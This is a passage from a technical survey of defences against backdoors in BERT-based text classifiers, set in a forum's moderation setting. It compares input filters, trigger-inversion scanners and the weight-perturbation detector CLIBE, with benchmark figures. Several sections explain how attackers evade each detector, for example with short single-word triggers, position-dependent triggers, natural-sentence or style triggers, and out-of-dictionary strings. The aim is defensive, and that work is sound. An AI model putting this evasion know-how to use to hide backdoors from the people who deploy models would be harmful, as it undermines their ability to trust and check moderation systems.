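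RAP also worked on backdoors that had survived clean fine-tuning. It missed between 0.6% and 8.9% of poisoned texts when the backdoor was planted with the method of Kurita and colleagues, using two trigger words per text, and at most 2.2% when the trigger was a fixed sentence.

### The three filters in an independent benchmark

Cui and colleagues got much worse results when they ran ONION, STRIP and RAP on the same backdoored BERT classifiers. The data were single sentences from film reviews, averaging about 19 words. The first four rows give the ASR after filtering, and the last gives the accuracy of an untampered classifier, counting a wrongly rejected text as an error.

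| | No filter | ONION | STRIP | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 21% | 94% | 91% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 96% | 97% | 46% |
| Syntactic trigger | 86% | 93% | 86% | 32% |
| Style trigger | 77% | 83% | 78% | 52% |
| Accuracy, untampered classifier | 91% | 87% | 91% | 46% |

STRIP did almost nothing against any of the four triggers. ONION was the only filter that stopped most rare words. RAP stopped more of the other triggers, but often by rejecting clean texts as well. With RAP, accuracy on clean texts fell to 66% for the classifier with the sentence backdoor and to 52% for the one with the style backdoor. Cui and colleagues concluded that the existing filters are not good enough.

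The last row matters most to a deployer who does not know whether the classifier has a backdoor. If it has none, RAP provides no benefit and, in this test, halves the accuracy.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that RAP caught nearly every rare-word trigger. In the benchmark, RAP missed most rare-word triggers and did better on syntactic ones, the reverse of what its design would suggest, so the 32% for syntactic triggers needs confirmation before anyone relies on it. The two sets of results may differ because the benchmark used a separate implementation and texts shorter than most of the reviews Yang and colleagues used. Another possible cause is that RAP tunes its word and sets its threshold on the same clean texts, so the word may have a weaker or less regular effect on new ones. A deployer can check for this by leaving some clean texts out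 of the tuning and measuring how far the word lowers their predicted probabilities.

### When a swap deletes the trigger

STRIP's good results came from conspicuous triggers. Gao and colleagues put seven trigger words into each 100-word film review and ten into each 150-word complaint. When the filter replaces 70% of the words at random, each word has a 30% chance of surviving in a given copy. The chance that at least one of seven trigger words survives is about 1 − 0.7⁷, or 92%. For ten words it is about 97%, but for a single word it is 30%.

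This is enough to defeat the filter. Assume that one surviving trigger word activates the backdoor, that copies with an active trigger have an entropy of 0.08, and that other copies average 0.60. A text with seven trigger words then averages

0.92 × 0.08 + 0.08 × 0.60 = 0.12 bits

With one trigger word, the average is

0.30 × 0.08 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.44 bits

A threshold of 0.29, as in the film-review experiment, would flag the first text and pass the second. Gao and colleagues varied the trigger from 1 to 15 words and also found that longer triggers were generally easier to detect. Yang and colleagues made a one-word trigger work almost every time, so an attacker who controls the training loses very little by using a short one.

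Replacing fewer words would preserve more triggers, but it would also change clean posts so little that their labels would stay steady too. Yang and colleagues point out that the best share of words to replace depends on text length, which makes it hard to choose one setting for all data. STRIP can also deactivate a sentence trigger by changing a few words in the middle of it.

### Clean texts that look triggered

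Some clean texts keep their label however the filter perturbs them, so their entropy is extremely low. Gao and colleagues found a few such texts after planting ten triggers in a complaint classifier, one for each label. At false rejection rates of 0.5% and 1%, these outliers lowered the threshold so much that the filter missed a large share of the texts with certain triggers. At 5%, it missed fewer than 3% of the texts with each trigger.

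STRIP-ViTA averages the entropies of the individual copies, which can make this worse. Suppose half the copies of an innocent post score (0.99, 0.01) and the other half score (0.01, 0.99). Although the two halves get opposite predictions, each copy has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the average is also 0.08 and the post looks triggered. A classifier that is confident about almost everything would produce many such cases. Averaging the predictions first would give (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit, and the post would pass. This would not help with missed triggers, though, because a post that loses its trigger in most of its copies would also have a high entropy.

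### Triggers that depend on the rest of the text

Both filters assume that the trigger works in any surroundings. If a backdoor needs three particular words together, swapping 70% of the words leaves all three in only about 3% of copies (0.3³). Swaps also break up the sentence structure that serves as a syntactic trigger, and they dilute a style trigger. In both cases the altered copies behave much like copies of a clean text.

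RAP leaves the original words in place, which should help with these triggers. Yang and colleagues argue that their analysis extends to dynamic triggers if one treats each version of the trigger as a separate draw from a distribution. But they tested only fixed words and sentences as triggers, and the benchmark by Cui and colleagues offers at best mixed support.

RAP could also miss a trigger that works only as the first word of a post. RAP adds its own word at the start so that the classifier does not cut it off when a text is too long. This pushes the trigger into second place and switches the backdoor off. The probability of "benign" then drops sharply, and RAP passes the post because it flags only posts whose probability falls too little. The forum could close this gap by also flagging posts whose probability falls far more than that of any clean text.

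### DUBIOUS and DBMAP

Two filters from the TrojAI programme, *DUBIOUS* (Yudin and Izmailov, 2023) and *DBMAP* (Yudin and Izmailov, 2024), look for unusual responses in either direction. Reese and colleagues describe how both work. Before deployment, the deployer perturbs a set of clean inputs in various ways and records statistics on the model's outputs, such as the scores before softmax. These statistics define the range of normal responses. When a new input arrives, the filter perturbs it in the same ways and rejects it if the resulting statistics fall too far outside that range.

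Triggered inputs can change either less or more than clean ones, depending on whether the disturbance hits the trigger. STRIP assumes they change less. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, expected them to change more, because noise can damage the trigger and return the input to its correct label. In the example of a single trigger word under STRIP, 70% of the copies lose the trigger, so the predictions for a post first classified as "benign" become mostly "harmful". STRIP would treat these mixed or uncertain predictions as a sign that the post is clean, while a comparison with clean benign posts might show that such a large shift is abnormal.

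Yudin and colleagues note that weak noise may leave the trigger working, while very strong noise also changes the predictions for clean inputs. They therefore apply noise at several strengths and track how the output changes from one to the next. A text version could replace 10%, 30% and then 70% of the words.

This may not work well on a text classifier, though. Yudin and colleagues tested their approach on network traffic and Android malware, which have numerical features that, unlike words, can be altered with small amounts of noise. Reese and colleagues present DUBIOUS and DBMAP as suitable for any kind of data but give no accuracy figures in their description. They add that detection improves when the defender makes assumptions about the type of trigger, but someone deploying an unknown checkpoint has little basis for such assumptions.

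Another TrojAI team, from Boston University, disturbed the network instead of the input. Its filter ran each image five times with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, and compared the average confidence with that of a normal run. It treated an unusually small difference as a sign of a trigger. On text, this method would avoid deleting the trigger word, but the team used it in a round on images.

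### Running cost

RAP needs by far the least computation of the three main filters. Yang and colleagues estimate that one GPT-2 run takes about as much computation as one BERT classification, so the counts below are roughly comparable for a BERT-based moderation classifier.

| Filter | Model runs for a 25-word post | Runs for 100,000 such posts |
|---|---|---|
| ONION | 27 | 2.7 million |
| STRIP, 100 copies | 101 | 10.1 million |
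| STRIP, 20 copies | 21 | 2.1 million |
| RAP | 2 | 200,000 |

The delay for each post can be much shorter than you would expect from these counts, because the classifier can process STRIP's copies together. Gao and colleagues found that 20 copies were enough for their film-review and complaint classifiers. The time per text rose from 12 to 49 milliseconds for film reviews and from 84 to 118 milliseconds for complaints. The forum can also skip every post its classifier has already labelled harmful, because a trigger that makes threats pass can't have worked on those posts.

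Before deployment, the forum can measure how many innocent posts a filter would stop, but not how many triggered posts it would miss, because it has none to test. It could plant its own backdoor in a copy of the classifier and test the filter on that, but the result would apply only to similar triggers. The forum gets its first real evidence when someone uses the backdoor. If several flagged posts then share an odd word, the forum can insert that word into known harmful posts and check whether the classifier labels them benign.

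## Reconstructing the trigger from the model: trigger inversion

Trigger inversion, unlike the input filters, works before deployment. It searches for a short string that makes the classifier give the same label to almost any text. If the forum finds three words that make the classifier label nearly every threat "benign", it has good reason to reject the checkpoint.

### The search objective

Take one label y and suppose that it is the attacker's target label. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, define the search as finding the string t that minimizes

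(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ ⊕ t; θ), y)

Here x₁ to xₙ are clean texts with other labels, ⊕ inserts t into each of them, and L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to y. When planting the backdoor, the attacker minimized almost the same sum by adjusting the weights θ for a fixed trigger. The deployer now adjusts the trigger while keeping those weights fixed.

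Suppose the forum tries two strings on three threats, with "benign" as y. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| String | Probability of "benign" for each threat | Average loss | Threats labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| cf | 0.98, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.03 | 3 of 3 |
| thanks | 0.30, 0.05, 0.10 | 2.17 | 0 of 3 |

The forum doesn't know the target label, so it repeats the search for every label and keeps the string with the lowest loss. Shen and colleagues assume that this loss is much lower in a backdoored model than in a clean one, and they flag a model if its lowest loss is below a threshold. They set the threshold using a quarter of the training models that TrojAI supplied for each task. For sentiment classifiers, that was 12 models that they already knew to be clean or backdoored. A deployer with no such models has to use a threshold from someone else's experiments.

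Trigger inversion comes from work on image classifiers. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the model assign a given label to images of every other class. In a backdoored model, the trigger already does this for the target label, so the smallest patch for that label can't be larger than the trigger, which the attacker keeps small to avoid notice. The other labels have no trigger and should need much larger patches. The method therefore computes one patch per label and flags the model if one patch is far smaller than the rest.

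This comparison needs no reference models, but it needs several labels, most of them without a backdoor. The forum's classifier has only two. One of the two recovered strings will always be more effective than the other, and without strings from other labels to compare them with, the forum can't tell whether the difference is abnormal. The text detectors below therefore rely mostly on fixed thresholds.

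### Why gradients do not lead directly to words

There are too many possible phrases to try them all, so the search needs gradients to guide it. In an image, the search can follow the gradient in small steps, but tokens don't change gradually. The word "way" is token 2126 in BERT's vocabulary, and token 2127 is just another entry in the list. Gradients also can't pass back through the table lookup that turns a token into its embedding.

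Gradients can reach the embedding, so an obvious workaround is to adjust its 768 numbers directly and then look for the nearest word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) tried this on a TrojAI sentiment classifier with the trigger "immensity". The search found a vector that flipped all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", flipped only 25% of them. BERT's 30,000 or so embeddings are sparsely scattered through the embedding space, and most of the vectors that fool the classifier are far from all of them. *LMSanitator* (2023) also describes this approach as impractical, because it usually either fails to converge or produces invalid tokens.

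PICCOLO and DBS (the method of Shen and colleagues) instead search over mixtures of vocabulary entries. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes both in the same notation, where V is the embedding matrix and m is a list of weights, one for each row of V. The product mV is a weighted average of embeddings. The weights can change smoothly, so gradients can be used to adjust them. If m is one-hot, meaning one weight is 1 and the others are 0, mV is the embedding of one real entry.

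However, a mixture of a thousand tokens is not a word. Shen and colleagues found that optimizing the weights without further constraints gave extremely low losses for both clean and backdoored models. Training shapes a classifier's response to real tokens but leaves its response to mixtures largely undefined, so many mixtures act as false triggers. PICCOLO and DBS differ mainly in how they convert a mixture back into words.

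### PICCOLO: finding likely trigger words

BERT's tokenizer splits the trigger word "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". Liu and colleagues first adapted GBDA, an existing method for generating misleading texts, to search for three token mixtures at once. The strongest tokens it found were "im", "van" and "duty". No combination of its top candidates flipped more than 70% of the sentences, although the real trigger flipped all of them. Each mixture changed independently of the others, so the search could combine pieces of different words.

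PICCOLO mixes whole words. It represents an unknown word as a vector x of probabilities over a dictionary of 7,000 common words, and computes its embeddings as

e = x × M_w2t × M_t2e

The matrix M_w2t lists the tokens of every word in the dictionary, and M_t2e is the classifier's own embedding matrix. Both steps are matrix multiplications, so gradients pass through them. Since the longest words in the dictionary have seven tokens, every word gets seven slots, with meaningless padding tokens in front of the shorter ones. If x gives "immensity" a probability of 0.6 and "way" 0.4, the last three slots are:

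| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 "im" + 0.4 padding |
| 6 | 0.6 "men" + 0.4 padding |
| 7 | 0.6 "sity" + 0.4 "way" |

Raising the probability of "immensity" strengthens its three pieces together, so the search can't drift to a sequence like "im", "van", "duty". x is one-hot for the ordinary words of the input, and the rewritten classifier behaves like the original as long as the padding has no effect.

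For each candidate target label, PICCOLO takes four steps:

1. Insert an unknown word into up to 20 clean texts per label. Do this once at the beginning of the texts and once at the end, because some triggers work only in one half of a text.
2. Adjust the word's probabilities for 100 rounds to make the target label more likely. An extra penalty discourages the search from giving high values to many words at once.
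3. Take the most probable words from each search, 10 for a small version of BERT and 20 for GPT-2, and test them singly and in pairs. If any of them flips more than 90% of the texts, flag the model.
4. Otherwise, test whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of one of these words.

The last step makes an exact trigger unnecessary. One TrojAI classifier had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from this phrase flipped many texts. The three words "discern belief commentator" did, but PICCOLO ranked "commentator" only 330th among its candidates. Testing every set of three words from the top 330 would mean trying about 5.9 million combinations on 20 texts each, before trying different word orders.

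PICCOLO did rank "belief" highly, and it can test that word alone. BERT condenses each text into a summary vector of 768 numbers, from which the final layer computes the label. PICCOLO inserts "belief" into half of a set of sentences and trains a simple linear classifier to recognize, from the summary vectors alone, which sentences contain it. The weights of this linear classifier, θ, show which of the 768 numbers record the word's presence. PICCOLO then varies each number across its normal range and measures how much this changes the target label's lead over the other label. This gives an importance score I for each number. The test statistic is the dot product

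d = Σ θⱼ Iⱼ

The value of d is large when the model records the word in the same numbers that determine the label. Suppose the summary vector had three numbers, with importance scores of 5, 1 and 1. If the word's weights were 3, 0.1 and 0.2, d would be 15.3. If they were 0.1, 3 and 0.2, d would be only 3.7, because the model would record the word mainly in a number that has little effect on the label.

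Liu and colleagues argue that a backdoored model should score high because training on poisoned examples is much like training a model to detect the trigger's words. A clean model also encodes which words are present. In an ordinary BERT model, the researchers' linear classifiers detected 500 randomly chosen words with over 90% accuracy on average. But a clean model's label should not depend on a word like "belief". PICCOLO flags any score above 170. In the classifier with the seven-word trigger, "belief" scored 193, while the most likely candidate in a clean classifier, "ignite", scored at most 119.

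On 480 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's sixth round, half of them backdoored, PICCOLO missed 27 backdoors and wrongly flagged 18 clean models. Without the sensitivity test, it missed 95 backdoors and wrongly flagged 16 clean models. The test therefore accounts for much of PICCOLO's advantage over methods that look only for a string with a high ASR. Mixing words instead of tokens raised accuracy from 82% to 91%.

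Liu and colleagues scanned 3,839 models in total, 1,907 clean and 1,932 backdoored, with 17 kinds of backdoor. PICCOLO's ROC-AUC was around 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA and 0.53 for T-Miner, which is described below. Most of these models came from TrojAI, and PICCOLO also did well on models that TrojAI had withheld from the teams.

The forum could run the scan itself, since PurduePAML's *PICCOLO_backdoor_detection* contains the code the team submitted to TrojAI. The threshold of 170 is harder to reuse because Liu and colleagues chose it empirically. They describe it as roughly the highest score that any word gets in any clean classifier. A deployer whose model has a different architecture or task would need some clean classifiers of the same kind to set a new threshold.

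PICCOLO also detects fewer backdoors when the trigger words are missing from its dictionary. Liu and colleagues planted triggers made of words from a 14,000-word list that were not in the 7,000-word dictionary, and PICCOLO detected only 58% of these backdoors. With the larger dictionary, it detected 83%. They could not go beyond 21,000 words because their graphics processor ran out of memory. An attacker can avoid the dictionary more simply by inventing a string. *CSO-LLM* (2026) left PICCOLO out of its tests on the trigger "mb", one of the rare strings that Kurita and colleagues used, because PICCOLO's list did not include it.

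### DBS: a mixture that hardens into tokens

DBS searches for an actual trigger, and for this it needs mixtures that end up one-hot. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score w and converts the scores into weights with a softmax that has an adjustable temperature λ:

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/λ) / Σ exp(wₖ/λ)

With three tokens whose scores are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
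|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

At a low temperature, the mixture is almost identical to the embedding of one real token. But a search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on a token that flips few texts, because the loss changes abruptly from one token to the next. At a high temperature, the loss changes smoothly and is low in a large region around the true trigger, but most mixtures in that region don't match any token.

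DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it as the search proceeds. It checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is below a set bound, DBS halves the temperature and continues from the same scores. Otherwise, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores so that the search resumes somewhere else. Suppose the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. At 0.25, the mixture settles on the token "table" and the loss jumps above the bound. DBS then raises the temperature to 1.25, adds noise to the scores and resumes the search. It accepts a result only when the mixture has become a real token and the loss is still low.

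Shen and colleagues point out that in trigger inversion, unlike in most optimization problems, the defender can tell whether a better solution exists elsewhere, because the attacker trained the model to have a very low loss on the trigger. If a real token gives a high loss, it can't be the whole trigger, and the search should continue.

An ablation study measured what each part of DBS contributes on three tasks, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models per task. Without cooling, the search stayed among meaningless mixtures of tokens, and DBS wrongly flagged 13 to 15 of the 20 clean models. With cooling but no reheating, it flagged at most one clean model but missed 4 to 6 of the 20 backdoored ones. The full method also flagged at most one clean model, and it missed 1 to 3 backdoored ones.

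In the main experiments, DBS searched for ten tokens at once, using 20 clean texts per label. Shen and colleagues report testing 1,584 TrojAI models in total, but their counts for each round add up to 1,548. The table shows detection accuracy on the test models, where guessing would give about 50%.

| Method | Sentiment | Named entities | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 95.4% | 91.6% | 90.5% |
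| UAT | 85.4% | 89.7% | 78.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 79.8% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| ASCC | 76.6% | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| T-Miner | 52.0% | – | – |

Shen and colleagues adapted UAT, ASCC and the genetic algorithm to trigger inversion from methods for generating misleading texts. UAT replaces real tokens with other real tokens, using the gradient to estimate which replacement would help most. ASCC optimizes a mixture but has no reheating step. DBS's largest leads were 12.2 percentage points over UAT, 23.0 over ASCC, 27.8 over the genetic algorithm and 43.4 over T-Miner. On named entities, it led UAT by only 1.9 points. The genetic algorithm and T-Miner were so slow that Shen and colleagues ran them on only some of the models.

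Another 120 models came from three attacks that are more elaborate. Two use dynamic triggers, which the next section covers. The third uses a phrase trigger that works only when every word is present.

For the sentiment classifiers, DBS also used a clean classifier for the same task. A word like "wonderful" makes any sentiment model, even one without a backdoor, classify many negative reviews as positive. With the clean model, the search can reject words that also flip that model's predictions. PICCOLO has a similar optional term in its loss. The forum might use a moderation classifier from a different publisher as the clean model, but it would have to trust that publisher. If both models had a backdoor with the same trigger, the search would miss that trigger.

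A recovered trigger can also help to repair the model. Shen and colleagues inserted recovered triggers into correctly labelled texts and fine-tuned 20 backdoored sentiment classifiers on them. The average ASR fell from 98% to 5%, and accuracy fell from 90.9% to 89.2%. They used a tenth of the original training data. A deployer would have far fewer clean texts, so the result might well be worse.

### T-Miner: training a generator on nonsense

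*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) avoids the search over embeddings by training a second network to generate the trigger. It needs no clean texts. Instead, it builds 15-word sequences from random words in the classifier's vocabulary and labels them with the classifier. The second network, a text generator, then learns to rewrite sequences with one label so that they receive another.

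Three terms in the loss push the generator towards the trigger. The first rewards it for keeping most of the original words, and the second for getting the classifier to output the new label. These two alone would allow a different edit for every input, so the third penalizes variety among the edits, which favours an edit that works on many inputs. In tests by Azizi and colleagues, T-Miner missed none of 50 backdoored models with the variety penalty and 16 without it.

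In one example, T-Miner's generator turned "government wishywashy crippled all redundant" into "government analytical screenplay all accurate", which contains the trigger, "screenplay". T-Miner collects the words that the generator adds, along with likely alternatives, and keeps only the phrases that flip the classifier's prediction on at least 60% of a new set of nonsense texts.

Clean classifiers also have phrases that pass this filter, so T-Miner adds another check. It compares the classifier's internal response to each surviving phrase with its responses to 1,000 random phrases that have the same label. If the response to any surviving phrase lies far from every cluster of responses, T-Miner flags the model. The idea is that a planted trigger produces its label differently from ordinary words.

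Azizi and colleagues tested 240 clean and 240 backdoored classifiers on five tasks, with triggers of one to four words. T-Miner flagged all the backdoored models and only three clean ones. It made no errors on the 80 classifiers that separate hate speech from other tweets, a task close to the forum's. It rarely recovered a long trigger in full. For the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", it found only "stuffed", but it produced the phrase "goto stuffed wonderful", which changed the classifier's label on 98% of the nonsense texts.

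The three false alarms all came from restaurant-review classifiers, where natural triggers such as "delicious gem phenomenal" behaved like planted ones. T-Miner also flagged 16 of 40 clean spam classifiers. Azizi and colleagues chose the spam task because earlier work showed that even random changes to an email often altered the result, and they regard the alarms as a useful warning of that fragility. The forum would still have to decide whether a flagged model had been attacked or was only weak.

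T-Miner performs poorly on larger models. Its original tests mostly used LSTMs, an older type of network, and one small transformer design. Shen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tested it on TrojAI's sentiment classifiers, which are based on BERT and similar models, and found its accuracy close to chance. For the classifier with the trigger "immensity", the generator added a different word to each sequence, and none of the words in the published examples flipped more than 30% of texts. Liu and colleagues think the generator would have to learn in advance what triggers look like, which is very hard when a trigger can be any word or phrase.

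A group at Purdue University developed PICCOLO and DBS and also ran both comparisons, so an independent test would be useful. But Liu and colleagues also reran T-Miner on the older kind of network, where it reached 88%, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the whole drop. For a moderation classifier based on BERT, the forum should choose DBS or PICCOLO.

### Long phrases and several triggers

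Inversion depends on the trigger being short, because a long enough string can change any classifier's prediction. If 20 friendly words are appended to a threat, even a clean model may classify it as benign. Liu and colleagues found it easy to generate such strings for clean sentiment models, and a string can't be shrunk smoothly the way a patch of pixels can. The detectors therefore limit the length of the strings they search for, which makes a long trigger harder to recover.

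The share of backdoored models that PICCOLO detected shows the effect:

| Type of trigger | Sentiment, round 5 | Sentiment, round 6 | Named entities, round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single character | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Word | 83% | 90% | 94% |
| Phrase or sentence | 68% | 84% | 84% |

The trigger phrases in round 6 were random words, while those in round 5 were meaningful and sometimes longer than 30 words. PICCOLO missed most of the models whose trigger was a 31-word sentence beginning "An Outside Context Problem". Liu and colleagues suggest that a transformer represents a meaningful sentence in a more complicated way, so its individual words reveal less. A natural sentence, which an attacker may prefer because it looks innocent in a post, is thus also harder to recover.

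The attacker can also train the model to ignore incomplete triggers by adding parts of the trigger phrase to other training texts and leaving their labels correct, as in the phrase attack among the 120 extra models. The search then has few partial successes to guide it. DBS still classified 87.5% of the 40 models in this test correctly, but only with a loss threshold of 1, compared with 0.3 for the two dynamic attacks. Shen and colleagues could pick a suitable threshold for each attack because they knew which models had backdoors, whereas a deployer doesn't know which attack to prepare for.

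T-Miner can also miss triggers made of common words. Azizi and colleagues tested it on 150 models whose triggers were two to four words from the most frequent 5% of the vocabulary, and it missed 25. But making these triggers reliable required poisoning 25% of the training set instead of 10%.

Having several triggers for one label makes a backdoor easier to detect, if anything, because the search needs to find only one. In round 5, PICCOLO detected 93% of the models with more than one trigger. Azizi and colleagues planted ten three-word triggers in each of 50 models, and T-Miner flagged every model. However, a defender who finds one trigger still doesn't know how many others there are. If the forum blocked posts containing the recovered phrase and kept using the classifier, the attacker could switch to another trigger. Repairing the model with only one of its triggers might also leave the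 others working.

Inversion also needs a consistent trigger, because its objective averages the loss over many texts and so favours a single string that works on all of them. When the trigger is a writing style, the added words differ from text to text, and there may be no such string. Inversion can also fail when the attacker planted the backdoor in a general-purpose language model before anyone chose the classifier's labels. *LMSanitator* reports that PICCOLO barely converged on these backdoors, and predicts the same for DBS, which uses a similar search. The forum could inherit such a backdoor from an honest publisher who fine-tuned someone else's model.

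PICCOLO's search also seems to recover less of the trigger from newer models. *CSO-LLM* compared how faithfully several methods reconstructed planted triggers in classifiers based on the language models Qwen3 and Flan-T5. PICCOLO scored at most 6 out of 30 in any setting, and often 0. PICCOLO is designed to work from fragments, so it may still detect a backdoor when reconstruction is poor. But its sensitivity test can only examine words that the search has found.

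### Time per model and label

Reese and colleagues describe inversion as more powerful than examining a model's weights for statistical anomalies, but also as computationally intensive. They call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. For a two-label classifier the cost is modest:

| Method | Average time per sentiment classifier |
|---|---|
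| DBS | 3.4 minutes |
| PICCOLO | 4.7 to 8.6 minutes, depending on the architecture |
| Genetic algorithm | 28 to 29 minutes |
| T-Miner | 47 to 56 minutes |

Shen and colleagues measured DBS and the genetic algorithm on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and Liu and colleagues measured the other two. On the smaller classifiers in the original experiments, T-Miner took 14 minutes per model, after 57 minutes of preparation needed only once per vocabulary. The forum would run any of these scans only once per checkpoint.

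The number of searches rises with the number of labels. If a trigger works on texts of every class, the deployer has to run N searches for a classifier with N labels. If it works on only one source class, the deployer has to search every pair of source and target labels, which takes N(N − 1) searches. That is 2 for the forum's classifier and 90 for one with ten labels. At DBS's speed of about 100 seconds per search, 90 searches would take about two and a half hours.

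A scan can save most of this time by dropping unpromising labels early. K-Arm, an image method that Reese and colleagues describe, works on one label at a time and usually picks the one whose trigger is shrinking fastest. It sometimes picks another at random, in case the true target label's trigger shrinks slowly at first. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every label in full. Shen and colleagues used a simpler version for named-entity models. They gave every pair of labels 20 rounds of optimization and continued with only the two most promising pairs. Running those two for the full 200 rounds would reduce the scan of a ten-label classifier from 18,000 rounds to 2,160, or about 18 minutes. However, a backdoor whose loss falls slowly at first may be dropped with the clean pairs.

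## Finding backdoors whose trigger is not a fixed phrase

Because a style or syntactic trigger changes each text differently, trigger inversion may have no single string to find. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, measured how close a search could get with the syntactic trigger from *Hidden Killer*, which rewrites a text to open with a subordinate clause. They took the phrases that this rewriting produces most often and tested them on ten backdoored BERT film-review classifiers:

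| Phrase | Share of triggered texts containing it | ASR of the phrase alone |
|---|---|---|
| when you | 32% | 41% |
| if you | 21% | 37% |
| when they | 7% | 41% |
| "when you" and "if you" together | – | 63% |

None of these reaches the 90% that PICCOLO requires. With only about 20 sample texts, a weaker phrase could reach 90% by chance, but this rarely happens. A phrase that works on 60% of a set of 400 texts has a 0.3% chance of working on at least 90% of 20 texts drawn at random from that set.

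Other dynamic triggers leave defenders even less to find. In a perplexity backdoor, the attacker gives each text to a language model and appends the model's continuation. The classifier learns to react to machine-written text, whatever the words are. Zeng and colleagues point out that texts with style or perplexity triggers don't even share frequent phrases.

PICCOLO nevertheless reported good results on dynamic triggers, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.9, a figure that Reese and colleagues repeat. Zeng and colleagues got much lower figures, given below. They found that success on the syntactic trigger depended heavily on which clean texts the search used, and a deployer would have to know the trigger to choose the right ones.

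For images, one TrojAI team avoided the problem by searching for a pattern in the network's activations instead of its input. Reese and colleagues report that this method, FeatureRE, detected backdoors with 93% accuracy, including some triggered by an image style, but they give no results for text.

### CLIBE: changing the weights instead of the text

CLIBE searches for a small change to the classifier's weights that flips its predictions on a few texts, without editing the texts themselves. The idea is that a dynamic trigger is complicated enough to need many dedicated neurons, which stay inactive on ordinary text. A small change to the weights can activate them without any trigger. Since these neurons override the rest of the network, the same change should flip the predictions on most other texts too. In a clean classifier, the change has to work against what the model has learned, and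 it should carry over less well to other texts.

The method has five steps:

1. Collect up to 500 reference texts for each label. The suspect classifier supplies the labels, and CLIBE keeps texts on which it is very confident, for example above 90%.
2. Choose a source label and a suspected target label, such as harmful and benign, and take up to 80 of the source texts.
3. Adjust the weights in one layer to make the classifier give these texts the target label.
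4. Run the altered classifier on the remaining source texts. For each one, record the margin, which is the target label's score before softmax minus the highest score of any other label.
5. Measure how concentrated the margins are. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every pair of labels, and flag the classifier if any pair's margins are concentrated enough.

With λ set to 1, the search in step 3 minimizes

Σ max(−m(x), −1) − λ Σ sim(h(x), h(x′))

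Here m(x) is the margin of text x, h(x) is the summary vector from which the classifier computes the label, and sim is the cosine similarity between two such vectors. The first sum rewards a higher margin, up to 1. The second rewards similar summary vectors across all the texts, because a backdoored model tends to compute similar vectors for triggered texts.

Without limits, this search could force any classifier to give every text the same label. CLIBE therefore alters only three matrices in one attention layer, the fourth of BERT's twelve. It multiplies each weight by 1 + δ and caps the size of δ across each column of 768 weights. For BERT the cap is 2.0, which allows a typical change of about 7% per weight (2.0/√768). To make the 80 texts harder to memorize, CLIBE also limits the change's effect to the first ten token positions and fills the others with numbers from another, unaltered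 text.

CLIBE measures how concentrated the margins are by sorting them into bins 0.5 wide and computing the entropy of the bins' shares. STRIP computes the entropy of a prediction in the same way, but CLIBE uses natural logarithms. More concentrated margins have lower entropy. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a toxicity classifier with a style backdoor had an entropy of 1.11, about the same as margins spread evenly over three bins, while a clean one had 2.89, equivalent to about 18 bins. The threshold is 2.0, roughly the entropy of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

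The average margin is a simpler statistic, but an attacker could keep it low by training the model to give triggered texts only 60% confidence. The margins would still be close together.

Zeng and colleagues prove that a small weight change can flip the predictions of a backdoored model but not those of a clean one, though their proof covers only a two-layer network and idealized data. Their experiments are more relevant to a deployer. When they skipped step 3 and measured the entropy of unaltered news classifiers, they caught 2.5% to 37.5% of the backdoored ones, depending on the trigger and architecture. With step 3, they caught 80% to 100%.

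The reference texts are easy to obtain. The researchers took theirs from Wikipedia articles, and texts from ChatGPT also worked. The forum could use its own posts without labelling them, and it wouldn't have to worry much about triggered posts among them, since replacing 20% of the collected texts with triggered ones barely changed the results.

### Results on three dynamic triggers

Zeng and colleagues report testing 1,080 backdoored and 960 clean classifiers, but their counts for the separate tests add up to more than 1,080 backdoored models. The classifiers were based on either BERT or RoBERTa, a later model with nearly the same design, and covered film reviews, restaurant reviews, toxicity and news. The table averages the main results over both architectures and all four tasks, with 320 backdoored models for each trigger.

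| | Perplexity | Style | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models that CLIBE flagged | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| ROC-AUC, CLIBE | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ROC-AUC, DBS | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| ROC-AUC, PICCOLO | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| ROC-AUC, FreeEagle | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

CLIBE wrongly flagged an average of 3.4% of the clean models. FreeEagle, a backdoor detector for image models adapted here to text, scores how likely each label is to be an attacker's target.

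The comparison is somewhat unfair to PICCOLO because it ranks models only by the ASR of the recovered words and omits PICCOLO's sensitivity test. But Zeng and colleagues say that the backdoored models generally weren't very sensitive to those words.

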